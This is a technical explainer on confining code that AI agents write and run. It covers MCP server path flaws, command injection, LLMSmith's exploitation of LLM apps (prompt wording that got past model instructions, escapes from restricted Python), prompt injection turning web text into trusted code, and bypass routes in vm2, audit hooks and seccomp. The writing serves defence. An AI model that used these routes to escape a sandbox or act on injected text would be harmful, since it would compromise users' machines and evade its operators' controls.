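A tool that is meant to write files needs a correct path check. Anthropic's filesystem server is a Node.js program that offers file tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. The server lets a model read, write and list files, but only in folders that the user names when starting it. In March 2025, Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two ways around that limit.

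The server accepted any path that began with the name of an allowed folder. If the user had allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the server also accepted `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate folder next to it. Beber showed in *EscapeRoute* that a model could list, read and write files there (CVE-2025-53110). Requiring a slash after the folder's name would have prevented this.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But the same block of code handled both this error and the error for files that didn't exist yet, which a model must be able to create. In either case, the server treated the path as a new file and checked only whether the folder containing it was allowed. If a link in an allowed folder led to a forbidden place, the server therefore approved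 the request, and Node.js followed the link.

Beber used such a link to read `/etc/sudoers`, the file that lists who may act as administrator. In his demonstration, a user with few rights created the link and the server ran for a user with more, so the attack needed some access to the machine beforehand. He also used the server to write a file into the folder of programs that macOS starts at login, and the calculator opened when the user next signed in. During the tests, Claude wrote that the mismatch between the folder it had accessed and the server's list of allowed folders might be a security vulnerability, but only after the server had carried out the request.

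Anthropic released fixes on 1 July 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the symbolic link flaw 7.3 out of 10.

### Shell strings and argument lists

Tools that run commands have a different weak point. Suppose a tool counts the lines in a file that the model names. A developer could write it in two ways:

```python
subprocess.run(f'wc -l {name}', shell=True)   # a shell reads the whole string
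subprocess.run(['wc', '-l', name])            # wc receives the name as it is
```

With `sales.csv` as the name, both lines do the same thing. If the name is `sales.csv; date`, the shell in the first version treats the semicolon as the end of a command and runs a second program, `date`. An attacker could put a harmful command there instead. The second version doesn't use a shell. Python passes the list to the kernel in an `execve` call, and `wc` looks for a file named `sales.csv; date` and reports that it doesn't exist. Node.js offers the same choice between `child_process.exec`, which takes a string for a shell, and `execFile`, which takes a program and a list of arguments.

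The mistake in the first version is called command injection. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists building shell commands by joining strings as a common example. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that command injection is the most common flaw in a collection of 53 MCP server vulnerabilities, with 27 cases, compared with nine of path traversal. Attackers triggered most of the 53 flaws through tool calls, in which the model supplies the arguments.

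An argument list stops the shell from misreading a value, but the program that receives the value can still misread it. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some have options that start other programs or write files. Developers can often keep a value from being treated as an option by putting `--` before it, which tells many Unix programs that no more options follow.

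Passing arguments as a list also doesn't help if the attacker chooses the program. AutoGen Studio took both the program name and the argument list from the hostile page, so the attacker could name a shell as the program and give it a command to run.

### How often researchers find these flaws

Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to count code execution flaws in LLM software with a tool called LLMSmith, which they presented at a security conference in October 2024. LLMSmith searches a framework's source code for calls to functions that can run code, such as `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`, then traces the chain of callers back to a function that the framework offers to application developers. The tool doesn't trace what data passes along this chain, so the researchers checked by hand whether text from a user or a model could reach the function that runs code.

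The researchers applied LLMSmith to 11 frameworks and found 51 chains, 44 of which they could use to run code of their choice. PyCG, an existing Python analysis tool, found only 13 chains and timed out on the larger frameworks. The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities from LLMSmith's chains, of which 19 allowed code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. In most cases, the framework passed code from the model to a function such as `exec` without checking it.

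The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use these frameworks. A model can invent plausible output for code that was never run, so they asked each application for results that a model was unlikely to guess, such as the hash of a random string (a long number computed from the text). If the answers were right, they tried system commands, then network connections, then downloading a program that would give them lasting control.

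Seventeen of the 51 attacks succeeded, 16 by running code and one by sending commands to a database. Of the 16, seven needed no special technique, seven needed wording that got around the model's instructions, and two needed code that escaped a restriction in the Python environment. Fourteen gave the researchers lasting control of the server.

One in three is a high rate, but the researchers had picked applications likely to be vulnerable. They succeeded against 14 of the 24 whose source code they had, and only three of the other 27. The 34 failures don't show that the remaining applications were well defended, since 13 of those applications were broken and ten couldn't run code. Only two were safe because of a restriction on where the code ran. Both used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the user's browser, so the model's code never ran on the server.

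Later tools automate more of this work. According to *No Attack Required* (2026), AgentFuzz traces how data flows to dangerous functions, then has a model write prompts to trigger them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) does something similar for MCP servers, and confirms a flaw only if an ordinary-language prompt makes an agent call the vulnerable tool and the harmful effect follows.

Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. An attack had to pass through a language model in only 41 of them. They left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be higher, but most of the flaws were evidently ordinary software errors. The largest group among the 41, with 20 cases, was the kind LLMSmith had looked for, in which a program executed code or an expression that the model had written. In seven others, the harm came through the model's choice of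 a tool or its arguments. Only two of the 53 flaws in the MCP server collection were code injection. Frameworks often exist to run code that a model writes, whereas an MCP server mostly receives arguments for existing functions, so the low number needn't mean that developers have stopped passing model output to `exec`.

Attackers can abuse some tools without exploiting a flaw. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet and found 687 tools that ran shell commands without any access control. An outsider could run commands through these tools directly, without having to trick a model. Of the servers the paper examined in operation, 91.8% had no login layer based on OAuth, the usual standard for granting one program access to another.

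## The case for restricting the language

A script gets most of the powers described in the previous section through something in its source code, such as an import, a call to a built-in function or the name of an attribute. Several agent frameworks therefore run the model's code inside the host program's process but restrict the language first. If a script can't import `os` or call `open`, it has no ordinary way to open a file, even though the process it runs in has all of the user's authority.

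The idea of restricting a language predates language models. Web content management systems that let users add short scripts through the browser use RestrictedPython, a library for running a safe subset of Python. Its documentation compares the approach to the Ravenscar profile, a reduced form of the Ada language for safety-critical systems.

### Checking the syntax tree

Before Python runs a script, it parses the text into a syntax tree, in which each node represents a construct such as an assignment, a loop or a function call. For `total = price * 2`, the tree looks roughly like this:

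```
Assign
├── target: Name 'total'
└── value:  BinOp
            ├── left:  Name 'price'
            ├── op:    Mult
            └── right: Constant 2
```

A checker compares the type of each node in the syntax tree with its rules. This is more reliable than searching the text for forbidden words. The words `import os` inside a string produce a harmless `Constant` node, while a real `import os` statement produces an `Import` node however the programmer spaces it.

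RestrictedPython has a method for each node type it permits and rejects every other type. RestrictedPython's *API overview* notes that any syntax added in a future version of Python will therefore be forbidden until someone writes a method for it. A list of banned types would allow new syntax until someone banned it. According to RestrictedPython's *Usage in frameworks and Zope*, if the check finds an error, the host program gets error messages and no compiled code, so none of the script can run.

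Node types alone don't settle whether a script is safe. Reading an attribute produces the same type of node whether the attribute is a sales total or a route into the interpreter, and the checker often can't tell which object the script will be using. RestrictedPython therefore rewrites these operations as calls to guard functions, which the host program supplies. Take this line:

```python
report.total = report.total + row[0]
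```

After rewriting, it becomes roughly:

```python
_write_(report).total = _getattr_(report, 'total') + _getitem_(row, 0)
```

When the line runs, `_getattr_` receives the actual object and the attribute's name, and either returns the value or raises an error. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* describes a default version that blocks any name beginning with an underscore, including the internal references to classes that the hotel agent's flaw depended on. It also blocks the string method `format`, which can read attributes named inside a string, where the rewriting doesn't apply.

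### Removing imports and built-in functions

RestrictedPython's documentation warns that restricted compilation isn't enough by itself, because the script could still call any library. The host program also has to limit which names are available to the script when it starts.

Python's `exec` function accepts a dictionary of global names. Its `__builtins__` entry contains the built-in functions, and the host can replace them with a shorter set. If that set omits `open`, a script that calls `open('sales.csv')` will still compile but will stop with the error `name 'open' is not defined` when it reaches the call.

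The host can limit imports in the same place. Python runs `import csv` by calling the built-in function `__import__`, so the host can substitute a version that accepts only listed modules. A checker can also compare the module names in the syntax tree with the list before the script starts.

### DrugClaw's subset of Python

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, combine these methods in an agent that answers questions about medicines. DrugClaw has 57 search tools for sources such as US drug labels and reports of side effects. Forcing all of them into one fixed interface would have lost the search options particular to each source, while letting the model run any Python would have been unsafe. The researchers instead have the model write a short program for each search, under these rules:

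| Part of the program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Node types | Nine banned: `While`, `With`, `AsyncWith`, `AsyncFor`, `AsyncFunctionDef`, `ClassDef`, `Global`, `Nonlocal`, `Lambda` |
| Imports | Only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics` |
| Built-in functions and types | Only 24, such as `len`, `sum`, `float` and `print` |
| The search tool | A proxy, or stand-in object, which refuses internal attributes such as `__class__` |
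| Running time | A limit set for each call, after which a timer signal (`SIGALRM`) stops the program |

Suppose a user asks how strongly the cancer drug imatinib blocks its target, a protein called ABL1. Laboratories report this as an IC50, the concentration that halves the target's activity, and their results vary, so the model might calculate a median. The tool and field names in this example are invented:

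```python
import statistics

records = skill.retrieve('imatinib ABL1')
values = [float(r['ic50']) for r in records if r['unit'] == 'nM']
if values:
    print(statistics.median(values))
```

The tree contains an import, assignments, calls, a list comprehension and an `if`, none of which is banned. `statistics` is a permitted module, and `float` and `print` are permitted built-ins. `retrieve` isn't an internal attribute, so the proxy passes the call to the real search tool. That tool contacts the database using its own unrestricted code, and the program prints the median if it finishes in time.

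The first half of the earlier sales script does less well:

```python
import csv

with open('sales.csv', newline='') as source:
    total = sum(float(row['amount']) for row in csv.DictReader(source))
```

`csv` isn't one of the four permitted modules and `With` is a banned node type, so the checker rejects the program before it runs. If the model rewrote the program without either, it would pass the check, but the call to `open` would fail at runtime because `open` isn't among the 24 permitted names. Rules this strict would block many harmless programs, including this one.

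After any failure, DrugClaw runs the tool's ordinary search with the original question, so the user still gets an answer. It logs the failure but doesn't show it to the user.

The time limit is necessary despite the ban on `while` loops, because a `for` loop can also run forever if it keeps adding items to the end of the list it is looping over.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the checker rejected fewer than 1% of the programs, and fewer than 0.5% of tool calls timed out. A model can evidently keep to a very small language when the task is narrow. But the programs came from ordinary questions about medicines, so these figures don't measure how well the rules would hold against hostile code.

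### Evaluating the tree directly

DrugClaw and RestrictedPython pass the checked program to the ordinary Python interpreter. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that write code, instead uses `LocalPythonExecutor`, a small interpreter written in Python that carries out the program's syntax tree one operation at a time. For `total = price * 2`, it looks up `price` in its own table of variables, multiplies the value by 2 and stores the result as `total`. It raises an error for any operation that its developers haven't defined.

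An evaluator of this kind can check actual values as the script runs. Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial *Secure code execution* gives the example of Python's `random` module, which is on the default list of permitted imports but, like `logging`, holds a reference to `os`. A script can import `random`, but if it tries to reach `os` through that reference, the evaluator stops the script with the message "Forbidden access to module: os". The evaluator also counts operations and interrupts a `while` loop after a million iterations.

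These checks don't cover code inside the libraries a developer permits, because that code runs in the ordinary interpreter or as native code. The tutorial gives the example of Pillow, an image library. A script allowed to use it could fill the disk by saving thousands of images without breaking any of the executor's rules.

### Contexts and proxies in JavaScript

JavaScript is in some ways easier to restrict than Python, because its functions for files and processes all come from Node.js. Node's `vm` module can run a script without them. The module creates a context, a separate set of global objects with its own `Object`, `Array`, `Function` and so on. A script in a new context has no `process` or `require` unless the host program adds them, and the host can also switch off `eval`.

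A context isolates code much less effectively once the host shares an object with it. JavaScript objects are linked to the constructors that made them, so a script can follow the links from a host object to the host's `Function` constructor. That constructor turns text into code that runs with access to the host's global objects, including `process`. The documentation of vm2, a library built on `vm`, includes a one-line script that uses such links to shut down the host program from inside a plain `vm` context. The same line produces an error under vm2.

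vm2 closes the route with proxies. In JavaScript, a proxy is an object that stands in for another and runs a handler function whenever code reads, changes or calls it. Suppose the host gives the script an object called `util`, which has a function `add`:

1. vm2 puts a proxy for `util` into the context and keeps the real object outside.
2. The script reads `util.add`. The handler fetches the real function and returns a proxy for that too.
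3. The script calls `add` with 1 and 2. Numbers carry no links to the host, so the handler passes them on unchanged and returns 3.
4. If the script passes an object or a function of its own, vm2 wraps it in a proxy before the host's code receives it.
5. If the script asks which constructor made `util`, it gets the `Object` belonging to its own context.

cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals*, a walk through vm2's source code, calls this two-way arrangement a membrane. The proxies can't do everything, so vm2 also rewrites parts of the script, including its `catch` blocks. An error from the host's code might otherwise arrive in a `catch` block as a bare host object, with its links intact.

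Scripts that need modules can run in vm2's `NodeVM`, where the developer lists which modules are allowed. The developer can also replace a module with a mock, such as a version of `fs` whose only function returns fixed text.

### Why developers choose this approach

A script in a restricted language can start quickly because it runs inside the existing host process and needs no new process or container. vm2's documentation describes containers and virtual machines as slow to start, although it gives no timings. This advantage is shrinking. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the current reference for smolagents, lists Blaxel, a service whose virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds. A model usually takes much longer than that to write a script, so start-up time matters most for programs that run many small scripts in quick succession.

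A language sandbox also needs no infrastructure beyond a library. A smolagents developer who wants to use the remote sandbox E2B has to open an account with another company, and one who wants to use Docker has to install it and maintain an image. Access keys are another problem. In Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial, code running in E2B couldn't call a second agent, because smolagents didn't send the model's keys to the remote machine. The tutorial suggested moving all the agents into the sandbox and giving it the key, which put the key in the same environment as the code the sandbox was meant to isolate.

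The strongest reason to restrict the language is probably that it allows control over individual functions and objects. A RestrictedPython guard can make only a sales report object read-only, while a system call filter can't single out that object. In an example from vm2's documentation, a script can by default replace the host's `add` function with one that subtracts, so that the host calculates 1 + 1 as 0. The developer can prevent this by freezing the object first. Host and script can also share live objects and call each other's functions directly, whereas data passed between separate machines has to be converted to text or bytes and back. By default, smolagents' remote executors use JSON, which can't represent every Python object. They also offer `pickle`, with a warning about its risks.

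Checking a script's syntax tree before running it can prevent half-finished work. If a script emails ten customers and then tries to import a forbidden module, a tree check would reject it before the first email, whereas a kernel rule would stop it after the tenth. smolagents' executor loses some of this benefit because it refuses a forbidden operation only when execution reaches it.

A language runtime can also refuse an operation with an error specific enough for a model to act on. When a script tries to import `os`, smolagents names the module and lists the permitted ones, so the model can choose another or use one of its tools. The kernel's "operation not permitted" error gives much less information. A detailed error is equally useful to hostile code.

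All of this works best when the script has little to do. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security company NCC Group, recommends limiting code from smolagents to things like calling tools, logic, maths and handling text. For databases or the internet, it recommends that developers write specific tools with their own limits, and it advises against adding to the permitted imports.

### What the makers claim

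The developers of these tools do not claim that they are completely secure. The current documentation for RestrictedPython says that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial called its executor a first layer of security and said that its developers had never seen it allow any damage, but acknowledged that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. The reference for version 1.26.0 says, "It is not a security sandbox". By then, NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* had recorded an escape from version 1.14.0 through permitted modules and functions.

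vm2's documentation is less consistent. Its list of features still says that vm2 runs untrusted code "securely", but a long disclaimer above the list says that researchers keep finding escapes and will probably find more. For code from completely untrusted sources, it strongly recommends stronger isolation. It considers vm2 suitable where the host and script need close integration, the code comes from a "relatively trusted source", and the developer adds other protections and accepts the risk.

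Whether a language model is a relatively trusted source depends largely on what it reads. An agent that works only on a company's own sales figures has little exposure to prompt injection, while one that browses the web may read an attacker's text on any page. Hugging Face's tutorial isn't clear on this point. It lists prompt injection as a way for malicious code to arise, but later says that targeted attacks on the executor would require a compromised model, which it describes as unlikely with well-known models from trusted providers. Text injected into a web page could cause an uncompromised model to write the same code.

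Some developers keep the language checks and put another sandbox around them. The *Code Security* documentation for KodeAgent, a small agent framework, describes a syntax check and a list of permitted imports as the first two layers of security. Code that passes all the checks then runs in Docker or E2B, with limits on memory, time and network access.

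## The case for permission checks in the runtime

DrugClaw's rules would reject the Python sales script before it ran, although the script does only what the user asked for. If developers put the checks in the runtime instead, a script can use all of JavaScript or Python and import the usual modules. But when it tries to open a file, connect to a server or start a program, the runtime compares the request with a list of permissions. If nothing on the list covers the request, the runtime raises an error and doesn't make the system call.

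The binding is a good place for this comparison because requests from many functions in the standard modules pass through it, and it receives the finished path as text.

### The Node.js permission model

By default, Node.js checks nothing, and a script can do whatever the user's account can do. The `--permission` flag switches on checks for the whole process. According to Node.js' documentation for version 26, the process then can't use any of the following unless the user adds the matching flag:

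| Resource | Flag that allows it |
|---|---|
| Reading files | `--allow-fs-read=<path>` |
| Writing files | `--allow-fs-write=<path>` |
| Network | `--allow-net` |
| Starting other programs | `--allow-child-process` |
| Worker threads that run JavaScript | `--allow-worker` |
| Compiled addons | `--allow-addons` |
| Compiled libraries called through `node:ffi` | `--allow-ffi` |
| WASI, an interface that gives WebAssembly programs access to files and other system resources | `--allow-wasi` |
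| OpenSSL's loaders for keys and certificates | `--allow-openssl-store` |

The process can't open its own inspector either.

Suppose the JavaScript version of the sales script is saved as `total.js` in the folder `/home/alice/sales`. It needs to read that folder and write one file:

```sh
node --permission \
  --allow-fs-read=/home/alice/sales \
  --allow-fs-write=/home/alice/sales/summary.txt \
  total.js
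```

The script runs without any changes. It can read everything in the folder and create or replace `summary.txt`, but it can't alter `sales.csv`, upload the total or start `wc`. If it tried to read a file elsewhere, it would get an error with these details:

```
Error: Access to this API has been restricted
  code: 'ERR_ACCESS_DENIED'
  permission: 'FileSystemRead'
  resource: '/home/alice/passwords.txt'
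```

Node.js's path rules can grant more or less access than the user intended. When a user grants a folder that exists, Node.js adds a wildcard, so the grant covers everything inside. If the folder doesn't exist yet, Node.js adds no wildcard, and the script can't write files inside it later unless the user grants `/home/alice/sales/output/*` instead. Node.js also ignores anything after a wildcard, so someone who grants `/home/alice/sales/*.csv` to expose only the CSV files grants the whole folder. Similarly, `/home/alice/sales*` also matches a neighbouring folder called `sales_private`. Beber found a similar flaw in Anthropic's filesystem server, but Node.js documents this behaviour.

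Some `fs` functions take an open file descriptor instead of a path. One is `fsync`, which makes sure that data has reached the disk. Node.js can't match these functions to a path grant, so it disables several of them when the permission model is on. A program that calls `fsync` to protect its data against a power cut will therefore fail even if it has permission to write the file.

The user can also put the grants in a configuration file, which makes them easy to review. If that file has a `permission` section, Node.js switches on the checks automatically. A host program should keep the file outside any folder the agent can write to, or the agent could change the rules for its next script.

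### Checking and dropping permissions

A running script can find out what it may do by calling `process.permission.has()`. Under the command above, it would get these answers:

```js
process.permission.has('fs.read');                                  // false
process.permission.has('fs.read', '/home/alice/sales/sales.csv');   // true
process.permission.has('fs.write', '/home/alice/sales/sales.csv');  // false
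```

The first answer is `false` because a call without a path asks whether the process may read all files, as Node.js' *process.permission* explains.

A script can also give up a permission with `process.permission.drop()`:

```js
const text = fs.readFileSync('sales.csv', 'utf8');
process.permission.drop('fs.read', '/home/alice/sales');
```

After the second line, Node.js refuses new attempts to read the folder, and the script can't undo the drop. The dropped path has to match the original grant exactly, so the script can't drop `sales.csv` alone when the user granted the folder. If the user had granted reads with a wildcard, the script could only drop all permission to read files.

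This lets a small trusted program load the data an agent's code needs, drop its permissions, and then run that code. But `drop()` affects only later checks. It doesn't close open files or network connections, and it doesn't stop child processes or worker threads. If the trusted program had connected to a company database, the agent's code might still be able to use the connection, so the developer has to close it first.

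### Finding out what a program needs

Users need to know what permissions a program requires, because granting too little will break it and granting too much leaves little benefit from the checks. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts the Node.js project, says that teams most often avoided `--permission` because they were unsure what their applications needed. Node.js added an audit mode in April 2026 to help with this, followed by `drop()` in May.

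With `--permission-audit`, Node.js makes the same checks but allows every operation. It publishes a message for each operation it would have refused, on an internal channel that the program can subscribe to. The message contains the name of the missing permission and the resource, such as a path or a host. Users can combine audit mode with grants, so that they see messages only for operations the grants don't cover. If someone sets both `--permission` and `--permission-audit`, Node.js enforces the rules.

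Suppose Alice forgot to give the sales script write permission. An audit run would still produce the summary, but would report that the script lacked permission to write `summary.txt`. She could then add that one path.

Audit mode is better suited to programs that run many times than to a script that an agent writes for a single job. It also offers no protection during the audit run. If injected text had led the model to write a script that reads a password file, audit mode would allow the read and then list the file among those the script needs. Someone would then have to notice that a script for totaling sales doesn't need it.

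### Deno

Deno makes the same kind of check but reverses the default. As Deno's *Security and permissions* explains, a program started without flags can't read or write arbitrary files, use the network, see environment variables or start other programs. The sales script would need the same two grants as in Node.js, and its first line would have to become an `import` statement:

```sh
deno run --no-prompt \
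  --allow-read=/home/alice/sales \
  --allow-write=/home/alice/sales/summary.txt \
  total.js
```

Without `--no-prompt`, Deno can pause when the script needs a permission the user hasn't granted. It shows the request in the terminal, and the user can allow it, refuse it or allow every request of that type. Scripts that an agent starts often have no terminal attached, so Deno raises an error immediately.

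Many of Deno's permissions can be narrower than those in Node.js. Deno's reference for its flags gives these forms:

- `--allow-read` and `--allow-write` accept a list of files and folders. A folder includes its subfolders.
- `--allow-net` accepts host names or numeric addresses, with or without a port, so `--allow-net=example.com:80` allows one service on one host. Node.js' guide to its permissions shows network access only as an on-or-off setting.
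- `--allow-run` accepts the names of programs, as in `--allow-run=git`.
- `--allow-ffi` accepts the paths of compiled libraries that the script may load.

Each of Deno's `--allow` flags has a `--deny` counterpart that takes precedence. With `--allow-read=/etc --deny-read=/etc/hosts`, for example, a program can read everything in `/etc` except `hosts`. Deno also has a permission for environment variables, which can cover a single variable, while Node.js doesn't restrict them.

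Deno's developers warn that `--allow-run` and `--allow-ffi` can undo all the other restrictions, and advise users to treat both as equivalent to `--allow-all`, which switches off the sandbox. A program that Deno starts doesn't inherit Deno's limits. The worst choice is `--allow-run=deno`, because the script can start a second copy of Deno with every permission. Allowing only a harmless program such as `git` can also be unsafe, because a script that can write to the folder containing `git` can replace `git` with its own program and run that.

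A Deno program can also give up permissions while it runs, but less permanently than in Node.js. After a call to `Deno.permissions.revoke()`, later code can request the permission again, and Deno prompts the user for it. With `--no-prompt`, those requests fail.

Deno's most interesting feature for agents may be its permission broker. A developer can have Deno send every permission check to a separate program, which receives the type of permission and usually the resource, and replies "allow" or "deny". Deno's permission flags then no longer apply. If the connection fails or a message is malformed, Deno shuts down the process. An agent's host program could act as the broker and take the task into account, for example by allowing writes to `summary.txt` only while the user is waiting for a summary. The broker runs outside the process that runs the agent's code, but Deno's checks still run inside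 it, so native code that bypasses those checks would also bypass the broker.

### Audit hooks in Python

CPython has no equivalent of `--permission`. Its audit hooks come closest. Python's table of audit events includes these four:

| Event | What is about to happen | What the hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | The script opens a file | The path, mode and flags |
| `os.system` | A shell runs a command | The command as one string |
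| `subprocess.Popen` | Python starts another program | The program, its arguments, the working folder and the environment variables |
| `socket.connect` | A socket connects to an address | The socket and the address |

Looking up a site's address raises another event, `socket.getaddrinfo`, which includes the site's name, so a hook can learn which site the script requested.

A hook can refuse an operation by raising an exception. The hook below logs each file that Python opens and refuses the other three operations:

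```python
import sys

def check(event, args):
    if event == 'open':
        print('opening', args[0], file=sys.stderr)
    elif event in {'os.system', 'subprocess.Popen', 'socket.connect'}:
        raise PermissionError(f'{event} refused')

sys.addaudithook(check)
```

If the Python sales script ran after this code, the log would list `sales.csv`, `summary.txt` and probably some files that Python opened for `import csv`. If the script called `os.system('wc -l sales.csv')`, Python would call `check` with the command, and the exception would stop the call before a shell started. Python gives scripts no function for removing a hook.

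Under Python's PEP 578, the runtime should generally terminate after a hook raises an exception, so such refusals aren't routine. Steve Dower, who wrote PEP 578, and Christian Heimes, the developer responsible for deciding on it, called the hooks "one piece of a complete security solution" in *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (2019).

PEP 578 gives two reasons for not offering the hooks as a sandbox. The first is that every earlier attempt to sandbox CPython had failed, because the interpreter needs the functions that a sandbox has to remove. For example, Python has to compile text into code to import a module from source. A sandbox can't remove that ability without breaking imports, but if the ability stays, a script has too many indirect ways to reach it. The second reason is that blocking intruders early may encourage them to use a quieter method, so PEP 578 treats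 detection as more important than early prevention.

Some people built sandboxes with the hooks anyway. In March 2021, the CPython developer Victor Stinner (2021) reported that a hacking competition had used audit hooks as the barrier in one of its challenges. Python's security team had then received several bug reports from the challenge. Stinner thought there had been a misunderstanding and asked for clearer documentation. Heimes (2021) agreed, saying that the hooks were for auditing and could help people analyse an event afterwards. This resulted in a documentation change, *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, which warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python, like the one above. It says that hooks used for security must at least be added from C before the runtime starts, and that modules that can change arbitrary memory,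 such as `ctypes`, should be removed.

### What the checks offer

Runtime checks are most convincing as protection against mistakes. If the script that empties the wrong folder has permission to write only in the temporary folder, Node.js blocks it from deleting anything outside that folder, even if nobody foresaw the bug or recognised it in the code.

Permission errors from Node.js and Deno are as useful to a model as the errors from smolagents' executor. Node.js returns the missing permission and the resource, and Deno's error includes the flag that would allow the operation, so the model can ask the user for access to one more folder.

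A check inside the runtime can also identify the code that made a request. Deno can log every permission a program tries to use, whether or not it allows the operation. With another setting, each entry includes a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running. If a CSV package secretly opened a password file, the trace could point to the package. Deno leaves stack traces off by default because they slow the program down.

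The checks should add little overhead. Node.js and Deno need only a few flags for them, not a container or virtual machine. For Python, PEP 578 reports no significant change in speed after the developers added audit events. Most programs in a standard set of benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower. Those tests had no hooks attached, and a hook that examines every file path would add its own overhead, which PEP 578 leaves to whoever writes the hook.

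Some supporters argue that the checks also help against hostile code. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), by the Node.js security engineer Ulises Gascón, considers a package that an attacker has modified. When an application loads the package, the added code runs a command to identify the user, collects the environment variables, sends them to the attacker's server and then deletes itself from the package. Without `--permission`, all of this works. If the user turns on the permission model and grants only the application's own reads, the code can still collect the variables, because Node.js doesn't restrict access to them, but it can't run the command, contact the server or rewrite its file.

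A few flags improve security considerably, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's script. However, the example attack doesn't include any attempt to bypass the checks, and Gascón says that the permission model shouldn't be the only defence. He also points out that grants apply to the whole process. If the application needs network access, the malicious package gets it too.

An agent's host program therefore shouldn't run the model's code in its own Node.js process. The host usually needs the network to reach the model, and any code in the same process would have that access too. The host should start a separate process with only the permissions the model's code needs. Deno can also run code in a worker thread with fewer permissions than the main program, although all the code on one thread has the same permissions.

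### The "seat belt" and code from an agent

The Node.js documentation calls the permission model a "seat belt", meant to stop trusted code from accidentally changing files or using resources that the user hasn't granted access to. It states that the model doesn't guarantee security against malicious code, which can bypass it.

This follows from a wider policy in Node.js' *Security*, which divides what a program handles into things the project trusts and things it doesn't. The project doesn't trust data that arrives over a network connection or the contents of files that a program opens. If such data can make Node.js itself misbehave, the project treats that as a vulnerability. The project does trust the operating system and any code that Node.js is told to run, including packages it loads while running. An attack that requires a malicious package therefore doesn't count as a vulnerability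 in Node.js. The project's current policy, which Gascón quotes, says the permission model is designed to limit mistakes in trusted code, "not to act as a security boundary against intentional misuse".

This division between code and data is reasonable for most software, because developers can choose which packages to install but can't control what strangers send to their web servers. An agent, however, can turn untrusted data into trusted code. Suppose it downloads a web page containing injected instructions, and the model follows them by writing a script. The page was untrusted data, but Node.js treats the script as trusted code. This attack requires no flaw in Node.js, and perhaps nobody reads the script.

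Developers can therefore rely on the permission model to contain an agent's mistakes, which is roughly what its makers designed it to do. It also hinders hostile code, but with no guarantee of stopping it. The Node.js project does fix bypasses it considers flaws, including three in March 2026, according to an earlier update from the OpenJS Foundation (2026).

Deno's developers have made a stronger claim, writing on their website that its sandbox lets people run untrusted code "with confidence". Their current security guide is more careful. For such code, it recommends that developers grant limited permissions, put the untrusted part in a worker with fewer permissions, add operating system restrictions such as seccomp, and run everything in a virtual machine or similar environment.

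## The case for enforcement by the kernel

Supporters of enforcement by the kernel treat all the code in the agent's process as untrusted, including the runtime (such as Node.js or CPython), the script, its packages and any native code it loads. They confine the whole process from outside. The kernel can't identify which package tried to open a password file, but it doesn't have to, because the same rules cover all the code in the process.

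Linux has several mechanisms for this. Each restricts something different, so most sandboxes combine a few of them.

### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Seccomp, short for "secure computing mode", is Linux's system call filter. A process gives the kernel a small set of instructions, which the kernel runs each time the process makes a system call. The result determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process. In plain words, a short policy might be:

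```
architecture isn't x86-64                  -> kill the process
mount, ptrace, io_uring_setup              -> "operation not permitted"
socket, if argument 0 is an internet type  -> "operation not permitted"
anything else                              -> allow
```

The policy checks the architecture because the same system call number can refer to different calls on different architectures. On an Intel machine, number 2 is `open` for a 64-bit program and `fork`, which creates a process, for a 32-bit one. `mount` rearranges the file system, and `ptrace` lets one process control another. `io_uring_setup` would let a process open files without an ordinary `open` call.

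When the sales script opens `summary.txt`, the filter receives roughly this:

```
call number    257 (openat)
architecture   x86-64
arguments      AT_FDCWD, 0x7f3a5c0e2b10, O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC|O_CLOEXEC, 0666
```

The system call's second argument is the address of the path in the process's memory. Filters have no instruction for reading that memory, and adding one wouldn't make path checks safe. One thread could pass the address of the text `summary.txt`, and after the filter approved it, another thread could replace the text with the path of a password file. The kernel would then open the password file.

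The same limit affects any call that keeps its options in memory. `clone3`, a newer form of `clone`, keeps its flags there. Some sandboxes therefore report `clone3` as unavailable, so that the C library falls back to `clone`, whose flags a filter can read.

An ordinary process must set a flag called `no_new_privs` before it can install a filter. The flag stops the process from gaining rights by starting a program that changes its user ID. Without the flag, an attacker could start such a program under a filter that falsely reported success when the program tried to give up its administrator rights. A process can add more filters later, but it can't remove any.

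### Restricting paths with Landlock

Landlock, which has been part of Linux since version 5.13 in 2021, adds the rules about files that seccomp can't express. A process uses it in three steps:

1. It creates a set of rules and lists the kinds of access they will control, such as reading, writing and deleting.
2. It opens each folder or file it wants to keep using, and adds a rule that links the file descriptor to the kinds of access it needs.
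3. It applies the rules to itself. The kernel then refuses any controlled access that no rule allows.

For the Python sales script, the rules could be:

| Path | Access |
|---|---|
| `/usr` | Read files, list folders, run programs |
| `/home/alice/sales` | Read files, list folders |
| `/home/alice/sales/summary.txt` | Write and empty the file |

`summary.txt` must already exist, because the second step opens it. The kernel applies the rules to the actual file, after it has copied the path and followed any links. If `sales.csv` were a symbolic link to a password file elsewhere, the kernel would refuse to open that file, whereas Node.js would follow the link.

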